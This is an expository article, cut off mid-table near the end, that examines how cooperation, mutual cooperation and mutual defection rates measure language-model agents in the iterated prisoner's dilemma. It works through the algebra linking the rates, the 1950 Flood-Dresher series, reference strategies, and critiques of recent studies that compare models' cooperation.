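# Cooperation, mutual cooperation and mutual defection rates as measures of language-model agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

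## The game, the three rates and the reference strategies

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and learn after each one what the other did. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first such series in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Later that year, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess. Researchers in many disciplines have since used the game to study when self-interested players cooperate.

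Researchers now have large language models play the game for ten or a hundred rounds, against a simple fixed strategy or another model, and report how often the model cooperated. Some also report how often both players cooperated and how often both defected. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that earlier researchers have used such games to argue that models are cooperative or selfish, that they do or do not reason from the history of play, and that they resemble people or differ from them. These arguments depend on what the rates measure, because two pairs of players can have the same cooperation rate after behaving quite differently.

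### Payoffs and the last round

In each round both players choose at the same time. The usual payoffs in points, with player 1's first, are these:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. T, the temptation, is the 5 points a player gets for defecting on a cooperator. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3, and P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection is the better move in a single round because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

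The iterated game usually has one more condition, 2R > T + S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a slightly weaker form, with R at least equal to the average of T and S, and notes that only some definitions of the game include it. The condition makes steady cooperation the best that two players can do together. If they took turns defecting on each other, each would alternate between 5 and 0 and average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, they would average 3.5 each and do better than steady cooperators, so a low rate of mutual cooperation would not be a sign of failure.

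When the game is repeated, a player can answer a defection in later rounds. How much this changes the problem depends on whether the players know which round is the last. If they know, a self-interested player defects in that round, because the other player will have no chance to respond. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before can't secure cooperation in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It needs strong assumptions about what each player believes about the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people in long games of fixed length play much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds.

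If the end is uncertain, the argument has no last round to start from. Experimenters usually create this uncertainty with a continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. With δ = 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average, but no round is known in advance to be the last. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium if δ is high enough. For a language model, a ten-round match has a known last round only if the prompt gives the number of rounds.

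### How a language model plays

A model keeps no memory between requests, so the experimenter's program has to supply any record of the match in the prompt, the text to which the model replies. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran tournaments among six players that all used the same small open model. Their prompts gave, in order, the rules and payoffs, the identities of the player and its opponent, both players' moves and points so far in the match, the model's latest plan for the tournament, and instructions for formatting the answer. Every five rounds the program also asked the model to draft a plan, criticise it and revise it.

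Tonini and Galke called the two moves "action_a" and "action_b" in their prompts instead of "cooperate" and "defect", which appear in many texts about the game that models have been trained on. In the tournament without teams, the prompt stated the objective as "Your goal is to have the highest personal score." They also withheld the opponent's identity in the first round of each match to test how a model treats an unknown opponent.

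After both players reply, the program looks up the payoffs, adds the round to the history and sends the next pair of prompts. Neither model's prompt includes the other's current move, so the choices count as simultaneous even though the program may request them one after the other. Ye and colleagues run ten-round matches and shuffle the order of the two requests each round. They ask each model to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with its action and a brief reason.

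When a reply contains no recognisable move, Ye and colleagues ask once more and record a defection if the second reply also fails. This keeps every match at ten rounds but counts some formatting errors as defections. A model that meant to cooperate throughout but gave two unrecognisable replies in one round would have a cooperation rate of 90%, and an opponent that retaliated would lower its own rate as well. Ye and colleagues log whether each reply was valid, so readers can separate formatting errors from chosen defections in the data, but not from the published rate alone.

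The payoffs in the prompt are also worth checking, because those are the ones the model plays with. Tonini and Galke illustrate the game with a typical matrix that gives 0 for mutual defection and −1 to a lone cooperator, but the sample prompt they print gives 1 and 0, respectively.

### The three rates

Take a match of N rounds and sort the rounds by outcome. CC stands for mutual cooperation and DD for mutual defection. In a CD round player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects; in a DC round it is the other way about. The three rates are then:

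- Cooperation rate of a player = rounds in which that player cooperates ÷ N
- Mutual cooperation rate, CC = rounds in which both cooperate ÷ N
- Mutual defection rate, DD = rounds in which both defect ÷ N

If CD and DC likewise stand for shares of rounds, the four shares add up to 1. A player cooperates either together with the other player or alone, so for cooperation rates p₁ and p₂:

p₁ = CC + CD  and  p₂ = CC + DC

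The average of the two players' cooperation rates is CC + ½(CD + DC). Friedman and Oprea (2012) write the same sum as c + 0.5s in *A Continuous Dilemma*, an experiment with human players who could switch moves at any moment. Here c is the share of time in mutual cooperation and s is the share in which exactly one player cooperates. They remark that most earlier authors report this individual rate, while their own headline figures are for c alone. The individual rate exceeds c by half of s, so a paper that reports 60% "cooperation" as an individual rate may describe a less cooperative group than a paper that reports 55% mutual cooperation.

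Because the four shares add up to 1, the average also fixes the gap between the two mutual rates:

CC − DD = 2 × (average cooperation rate) − 1

It does not fix their level. Nor do both players' separate rates, which only set limits. Mutual cooperation cannot be more frequent than the less cooperative player's cooperation. And if the two rates add up to more than 1, some of the cooperative moves have to fall in the same rounds, since there are not enough rounds to keep them apart. Hence:

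the larger of 0 and p₁ + p₂ − 1  ≤  CC  ≤  the smaller of p₁ and p₂

With cooperation rates of 70% and 60%, for example, CC can be anything from 30% to 60%. Once CC is known, DD can be calculated as 1 − p₁ − p₂ + CC. If a paper gives only the average of the two rates, the range for CC is wider because its upper limit rises to that average. At an average of 90%, CC must still be between 80% and 90%. The range is widest at an average of 50%, where CC can be anything from 0% to 50%.

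Within those limits, a natural benchmark for CC is p₁ × p₂, the value expected if the two players' moves in a round were statistically independent. A higher CC means that the players tended to cooperate in the same rounds.

### The first hundred rounds

Flood and Dresher had Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John Williams, of RAND, play one hundred rounds of the game for pennies. Flood (1958) published the series in *Some Experimental Games*, among six experiments and analyses of how well game theory fits the way people play. Most later accounts give only the number of times each player cooperated. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives 68 for player 1 (Alchian) and 78 for player 2 (Williams). By the limits above, these counts allow between 46 and 68 rounds of mutual cooperation.

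The money settles it. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reprints the payoffs, which favoured Williams, and the totals: 40 cents for Alchian and 65 for Williams. Let x be the number of rounds in which both cooperated. Alchian then cooperated alone in 68 − x rounds and Williams in 78 − x, and both defected in x − 46. Alchian earned half a cent for mutual cooperation, lost a cent for cooperating alone, gained a cent when Williams did so, and got nothing for mutual defection:

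½x − (68 − x) + (78 − x) = ½x + 10 = 40

So x is 60. The same sum for Williams comes to ½x + 35 = 65, which gives 60 again. The full count is:

| Outcome | Rounds | Alchian, cents per round | Williams, cents per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 60 | ½ | 1 |
| Alchian alone cooperates | 8 | −1 | 2 |
| Williams alone cooperates | 18 | 1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 14 | 0 | ½ |

Independent play at cooperation rates of 68% and 78% would have produced about 53 rounds of mutual cooperation and 7 of mutual defection. The real series had about seven more of each. The surplus must have come from stretches in which both men made the same move, such as moves 83 to 98, when according to Stanford University both cooperated without a break. There was also plenty of retaliation. Alchian resented earning half as much as Williams from mutual cooperation and kept defecting to even the totals, and Williams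 punished each defection on the next move. A single defection answered one round later gives one DC round and one CD round, so it adds nothing to either mutual count. Their running comments, some of which appear in *fairness vs goodness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, show Williams resolving to teach Alchian "the hard way" and Alchian complaining that Williams would not share.

Payoffs can fill the same gap for language models, because papers often print the average payoff next to the cooperation rate, as Ye and colleagues do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with both figures averaged over the two players, the algebra reduces to:

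CC = 1 + 3 × (average cooperation rate) − (average payoff per round)

A pair with a cooperation rate of 50% and an average payoff of 2.25 points therefore cooperated mutually in 25% of rounds. The method fails only when R + P equals T + S, because the cooperation rates then fully determine the average payoffs.

John Nash read a draft of the RAND report and commented, as Roth quotes him, that the experiment "really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game". A hundred rounds between the same two people are not independent observations, because each move depends partly on the earlier ones. Ye and colleagues accordingly treat the whole match as their unit of analysis and play 30 matches in each condition.

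### What the rate is a share of

The cooperation rate in the Flood-Dresher series is 68% for Alchian's hundred decisions, 78% for Williams's hundred and 73% for all two hundred. The mutual cooperation rate is 60%. If a paper reports only that "the cooperation rate was 73%", the reader cannot tell which decisions were counted.

Papers on language models differ on whether the cooperation rate covers one agent or both players. Ye and colleagues define it for one agent, as its cooperative moves divided by its ten rounds. That is the sensible choice in matches against a fixed strategy, because the other player's moves are not evidence about the model. For example, if a model always defects against an opponent that always cooperates, its own rate is 0%, but the average over both players is 50%.

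Tonini and Galke use the same formula but recompute it after every round, over all the rounds so far, and then average over all the players in the tournament. They add a separate rate for first moves only, whose denominator is the number of matches. The two rates can differ noticeably for the same model under the same conditions. In the tournament without teams, Cogito 14b had an average rate of 0.50 over all rounds (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.53) and 0.61 on first moves (0.53 to 0.69). The first-move rate is less certain because each match has many rounds but only one first move.

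When matches differ in length, the rates can also depend on whether they are averaged over matches or calculated over all rounds. Lengths differed in Tonini and Galke's tournaments because a player could leave a match early. Suppose one match has two rounds, all mutual cooperation, and another has eight, all mutual defection. The average of the two matches' CC rates is 50%, but the CC rate over all ten rounds is 20%, because the longer match counts for more. This gap may be systematic where players can leave, since matches with a bad partner are likely to end early.

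### Reference strategies

Fixed strategies are useful references because we can calculate their rates in advance. ALLC cooperates in every round and ALLD defects in every round. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Random play cooperates with probability one half in each round, regardless of history. Ye and colleagues tested their models against these four strategies. Grim trigger, which Nash described in his comments on the 1950 series, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round.

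The table gives the rates for a ten-round match without errors. Where random play is involved the figures are expected values.

| Player 1 v player 2 | Player 1's cooperation rate | Player 2's cooperation rate | CC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC v ALLC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ALLC v tit for tat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ALLC v random | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| ALLC v ALLD | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
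| Tit for tat v tit for tat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tit for tat v random | 55% | 50% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Tit for tat v ALLD | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Grim trigger v random | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Random v random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Random v ALLD | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| ALLD v ALLD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Some of these entries depend on the length of the match. Tit for tat loses only the opening round to ALLD, which is 10% of a ten-round match but 1% of a hundred-round one. Its rate against random play is 55% rather than 50% because it always cooperates on the first move, and the rate falls towards 50% in longer matches.

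Tit for tat's cooperation rate is 10%, 55% or 100% depending on its partner, even though its rule never changes. ALLC, tit for tat and grim trigger are indistinguishable as long as nobody defects, and any pairing among the three gives 100% cooperation throughout. Grim trigger also matches tit for tat against ALLD. The two differ only against an opponent that mixes cooperation and defection, where tit for tat keeps returning to cooperation but grim trigger switches to permanent defection after about two rounds on average.

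Rates from single matches vary widely around their expected values. Over ten rounds, a random player's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a rate of 30% or 70% in one match is not unusual. Over 30 matches, the standard deviation of the mean falls to about 3 points.

### Four ways to cooperate half the time

An average of 50% forces CC and DD to be equal, by the identity above, and leaves everything else open. Here are four sets of matches that all have it:

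| Matches | Player 1's cooperation rate | Player 2's cooperation rate | CC | DD | One player cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Strict alternation: CD, DC, CD, DC … | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ALLC against ALLD | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Half the matches all CC, half all DD | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The players' moves are unrelated in the first set and perfectly related in the second. The second pattern can arise without any agreement to take turns. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating until the match ends. If two models played tit-for-tat and the first reply from one of them was unreadable, a program that records unreadable replies as defections would turn a match of unbroken cooperation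 into one with no mutual cooperation.

ALLC against ALLD has the same average cooperation rate, CC rate and DD rate as strict alternation. Only the players' separate cooperation rates show that one side did all the cooperating. Readers can't tell the two cases apart if a paper averages cooperation over both players, even if it also reports CC and DD.

The fourth set is a mixture, and its average describes none of its matches. Real data can come close to this. In the version of Friedman and Oprea's experiment with eight decisions per period, the mean rate of mutual cooperation settled at about 30%, yet the most common result for a pair was no mutual cooperation, and about a third of pairs had rates of 75% or more. Studies of language models should therefore report the spread across matches. They should also report the mutual rates for each match, because a pair that alternates in step, cooperating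 together in one round and defecting together in the next, has the same pooled CC and DD as the mixture. The average payoff per player also differs across the four sets, from 2 points a round in the mixture to 2.5 in the pair that alternates out of step.

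## The cooperation rate as a trait of the model

When one person cooperates far more than another in the same game, we tend to attribute the difference to character. Many researchers interpret language models' behavior the same way. They assume that training gives a model a lasting disposition to cooperate or defect, and that the cooperation rate measures it. If so, ranking models by cooperation rate should give roughly the same order when the opponents or the game change. And if the disposition comes from the way a developer trains its models, the developer's next model should share it.

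### GPT-4 after a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) made an early claim of this kind in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games against each other and against scripted players. The prompt stated the number of rounds and called the moves F and J. When one scripted player defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the rest. Akata and colleagues explained GPT-4's high scores in such games by calling it "particularly unforgiving and selfish".

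In the version that appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Akata and colleagues added more models and printed GPT-4's defection rate against each opponent. Converted to cooperation rates, the figures are:

| Opponent | GPT-4's cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% |
| GPT-4 (self-play) | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100% |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% |
| Claude 2 | 30% |
| text-davinci-003 | 20% |
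| ALLD | 10% |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 10% |

This looks like grim trigger. "Unforgiving" is a fair description, but "selfish" is harder to defend, because GPT-4 never defected against ALLC, even in the last round, when it could have done so without losing points. Retaliation also raised its score. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 earned 90 points against the player that defected once, more than the 80 it would have earned from ten rounds of mutual cooperation. It did look selfish in another run, where it defected in all ten rounds after the researchers told it that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate. But when it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperation by round 3.

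The average also depends on the choice of opponents. In the table, GPT-4's mean cooperation rate is 70% against the five language models, including itself, but 40% against the three scripted players.

### Twenty-five models on the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating the cooperation rate as a trait of the model. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, trust and coordination games as well as social dilemmas. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds and the full history. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters and randomized both the letters and their order, so that a model's preference for a letter could not be mistaken for cooperation.

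Sixteen models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The other nine, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each. The prisoner's dilemma experiments used 13 fixed strategies, including ALLC, ALLD, tit for tat, grim trigger and random play.

The table gives each model's cooperation rate and its two conditional cooperation rates: how often it cooperated after the opponent had cooperated in the previous round, and after the opponent had defected. An asterisk marks the nine models that played only against fixed strategies.

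| Model | Cooperation rate | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6* | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5* | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1* | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
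| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4* | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Thinking) | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
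| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Thinking) | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.3* | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes the range as 48-fold, but that ratio is so high largely because the lowest rate is tiny. The gap of 70 percentage points is a more useful measure, and it is still large. The same models were much more alike in other games. Their scores on an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 in coordination games and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing a fraction of the group's average guess. It is about 0.5 for the cooperation rates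 in the table. The low cooperators are therefore unlikely to have simply failed to understand games.

Some evidence suggests that the difference carries over to other settings. On an index of trust, based on games where one player sends money and hopes for a return, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66 and GPT-5 Nano 0.03. But Llama 3.3 70B, with a cooperation rate of 19.9%, scored 0.59, above the average for Anthropic's models. High cooperators also did not ask for less in bargaining, so if there is a trait, it is narrower than general niceness.

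### What the models do in the last round

Affonso also compared cooperation round by round, again pooling the cooperation games, and distinguished three patterns. Some models keep cooperating to the end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round and in 56.9% of tenth rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were close to it. Other models stop abruptly, such as Gemini 3 Pro, whose cooperation rate fell from 86.9% in the first round to 54.1% in the ninth and 0% in the tenth. A third group hardly cooperates at all. GPT-5 Nano's rate never exceeded 2.7%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's never exceeded 18.5%.

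The patterns only partly correspond to which company developed the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in the last round, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, much as it did for the Gemini 3 models.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, and its cooperation rate barely changed between the ninth and tenth rounds. A simpler explanation is that it responds to the last move and ignores the round number, which would produce the same figures. Affonso grants that these models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

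Among other experiments, the best support for treating cooperation as a trait of the model comes from last-round behaviour. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. When the partner was generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if the reputation was bad. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ran ten-round matches with a known end. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match but in no earlier round, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated throughout. The Claude models therefore kept cooperating in the last round despite quite large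 changes in prompt and opponent, while the Gemini models' behaviour varied.

### How the models answer the other player

Affonso sorts the models into types by their two conditional rates. "Strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, usually return cooperation and rarely cooperate after a defection. "Grudge-holders", the Gemini 3 family, also usually return cooperation but cooperate after a defection less than 3% of the time. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, defect whatever the other player did.

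Only a small difference in behavior separates reciprocators from grudge-holders. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about eight of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro after about five of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 1.5% of defections, which meets the written definition of a grudge-holder, but the table of results lists it as a strict reciprocator. A low rate of cooperation after defection also doesn't show that a model holds a grudge, since the rate is exactly zero for both tit for tat and grim trigger.

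Llama 3.3 70B is an exception. In Affonso's experiment, it cooperated after 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22.2% of their defections, which Affonso treats as a strategic personality that rewards defection. Pal and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the same model. When they described the previous round's outcome and asked for the next move, 50 times per outcome, Llama cooperated all 50 times after mutual cooperation and 49 times after it had defected on a cooperator. A disposition fixed by training should not reverse like this between experiments. Affonso's result may be partly due to the mixture of games it came from.

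### Ten games under one heading

The main diagram in Affonso's paper labels the headline figures as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but according to the note to the table of rates, they cover all ten games in the cooperation category and all opponents. Only four of the ten games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Three are public goods games, in which four players each decide how many of ten tokens to contribute. The other three are about harvesting a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. In the bar game, it isn't obvious which choice counts as cooperation.

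The four prisoner's dilemmas are not equivalent either. One uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the "medium" version, T is 6, and taking turns defecting pays the same as steady cooperation. In the "harsh" version, T is 7, and taking turns pays more. A model that took turns with its opponent in either of these two games would have a lower cooperation rate, but neither player would score less than under steady cooperation.

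Pooling the games probably doesn't account for the extremes of the ranking. Affonso plots each model against each fixed strategy separately for the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Anthropic's frontier models cooperate in every round against ALLC and much less against ALLD, whereas GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash have low cooperation rates against every strategy. But a ten-point gap between models in the middle of the ranking could come from bar visits or harvests as easily as from the prisoner's dilemma.

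### Unequal opponents

The two groups of models also faced different opponents. Small models played much of the time against other small models, some of which almost never cooperate, while frontier models played only against fixed strategies, several of which cooperate readily. This difference alone would give a reciprocal model a higher cooperation rate in the frontier group, as it does for tit for tat.

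Affonso's counts make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded a decision by Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 50% of those that preceded a decision by Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose instead that every model's opponents had cooperated exactly half the time. If the conditional rates stayed the same, a model's cooperation rate after the first round would be the plain average of the two:

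| Model | Opponents' cooperation | Reported rate | Rate if opponents cooperated half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 72% | 71.5% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 39.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1* | 68% | 53.7% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 52% | 38.5% | 34% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56% | 50.3% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 56.8% | 42% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 31% | 1.5% | 2% |

The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 32 points to 12, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini from 15 points to 3. Much of the gap between Anthropic's cheap and frontier models may come from which opponents they played, though Affonso takes it as a sign that cooperation grows with capability.

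This correction is rough and may go too far. Some opponents cooperated more with Claude Opus 4.6 because it had cooperated with them, so removing the difference between opponents also removes part of the model's own influence. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had met opponents as cooperative as those of Claude Opus 4.6, the remaining gap would be about 17 points instead of 12. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate, by contrast, stays near zero with any mix of opponents, so it is a trait of the model in the ordinary sense.

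The comparison is fairer among the nine frontier models, since all were meant to face the same fixed strategies, and the range from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 is too wide to be due to chance. Rankings based on smaller differences are not reliable. With one trial per combination, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 63.8% to 79.3%, which includes the averages of all four Claude frontier models. The nine models also did not complete identical sets of matches, as the number per model varies from 56 to 90.

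### From one version to the next

Affonso found that cooperation rates changed between generations of the same developer's models, which is evidence against a lasting disposition. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The smaller Nano models fell from 15.1% in the GPT-4.1 generation to 1.5% in the GPT-5 generation. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models were in the group that played each other, and both trends remain after correcting for opponents.

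The paper overstates one consequence when it warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The defection rate nearly doubles between those two models, from 49.7% to 93.7%, while the cooperation rate falls eightfold. The figure of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Both trends seen in the small models reverse in the frontier models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, up from 23.0% for GPT-5.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

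Older results are different. In matches run by Akata and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 2 defected in 80% to 90% of rounds against every opponent, including ALLC. The Decoder's article *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* described a 2025 study in which Google's Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time at a continuation probability of 0.25, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating. Among the newer small models in Affonso's data, though, Google's cooperate and OpenAI's defect. The setups differ, so these contrasts don't measure change over time, but they make it hard to say how cooperative Anthropic's, Google's or OpenAI's models are without naming a specific model.

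The cooperation rates give only modest support to Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their rates, but assigning them at random to seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Models from the same developer also don't always write alike when choosing a move. Affonso scored how close each model's wording is to that of its developer's other models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, so they share a style, but OpenAI's averaged −0.60, which means that their wording was closer to that of other developers' models than to each other's.

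In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) concludes from a test of four Chinese models that the lab, not the country, determines a model's cooperative disposition. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in prose, and a single other model turned them all into code. In simulated populations where successful strategies spread, the aggressive ones took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the experiment used only one model from each lab, so it cannot separate the effect of the lab from that of the model version. Two versions from the same lab can differ widely, as GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 do.

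### Size and reasoning

The cooperation rate may be a trait of a model's size class. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* reports a public round-robin of more than 100 models over about 10,000 games, in which larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. There were at least 4,950 pairs of models, so each pair met only about twice, but each model played around 200 games, enough for a rough average.

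In some of Affonso's results, the larger model cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini more than GPT-5 Nano, all against the same kinds of opponents. But Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same rate. Some small models also cooperate often. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model cooperated in every round, and small Gemma and Falcon models in more than 87%. Phi, another small model, cooperated in only 28% of rounds with a fixed partner. Size may matter within a family of models that share their training, but it predicts cooperation poorly across families.

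*CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of social dilemmas, cites earlier work suggesting that models cooperate less as they get better at reasoning. In its own experiments, recent models consistently defected in single-round games, with or without reasoning. In Affonso's repeated games, letting a model think before it answered made little difference. The cooperation rate fell from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek V3.

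### Similar averages against the same partners

De Melo and colleagues came closest to a direct test, because all their models met the same scripted partners in equal numbers. Half the partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often leaving defection unpunished. The others were extortionate and cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while they took the larger share. The three newer models had nearly the same cooperation rate: 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54.4% for GPT-5.2 and 52.3% for Gemini 3. Rates varied more among the older models, from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 56.8% for Claude 3.5.

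The partner's strategy had a far larger effect. Averaged over the three newer models, the cooperation rate was 91.2% with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. That is a difference of more than 73 points, while the highest and lowest models differed by 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also appears in Affonso's data, with a rate of 70.9%. Its rate fell by 14 points between the two studies, which is more than any two models differed in the second.

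Cooperation is partly a trait of the model, but the average cooperation rate is a poor measure of that trait. A model tends to be consistent in whether it returns cooperation, whether it cooperates after a defection, and what it does when it knows the match is ending. GPT-5 Nano's average is informative only because the model defects whatever happens. The average for a reciprocal model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends as much on its opponents as on the model itself.

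The disposition also has to be attributed to a particular version of a model. A version's weights are fixed, so it can have a stable way of playing even if its successor plays differently. None of these studies compared a model before and after a particular stage of training, and Affonso accepts that the cause of the differences cannot be identified from the data. It is therefore risky to apply rates measured on one version to a later one, and published rates lag behind releases. De Melo and colleagues' paper dates from October 2026, yet its newest models are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) covers later models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but it uses a collective-risk dilemma, where a whole group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, so its results can't be added to a series of prisoner's dilemma rates.

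## The rates as evidence of equilibrium play

In De Melo and colleagues' experiment, the models' cooperation rate ranged from 18% to 91% depending on the partner's strategy. We would expect this of a player trying to earn points, which cooperates when that earns more points and defects when it doesn't. The variation is harder to explain if the rate is a trait. Such a player's rates show how well it responds to incentives, and we can judge that response against game theory, which predicts the rates that point-maximising players could produce with given payoffs and a given horizon.

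Pal and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this reading. They asked five models for an opening move 50 times under each of two prompts, one describing a single choice with no further interaction and the other an interaction "over several rounds". Both prompts used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, called the moves L and R, and included no instruction to maximise points.

| Model | Cooperation in a single round | Cooperation in the first of several rounds |
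|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
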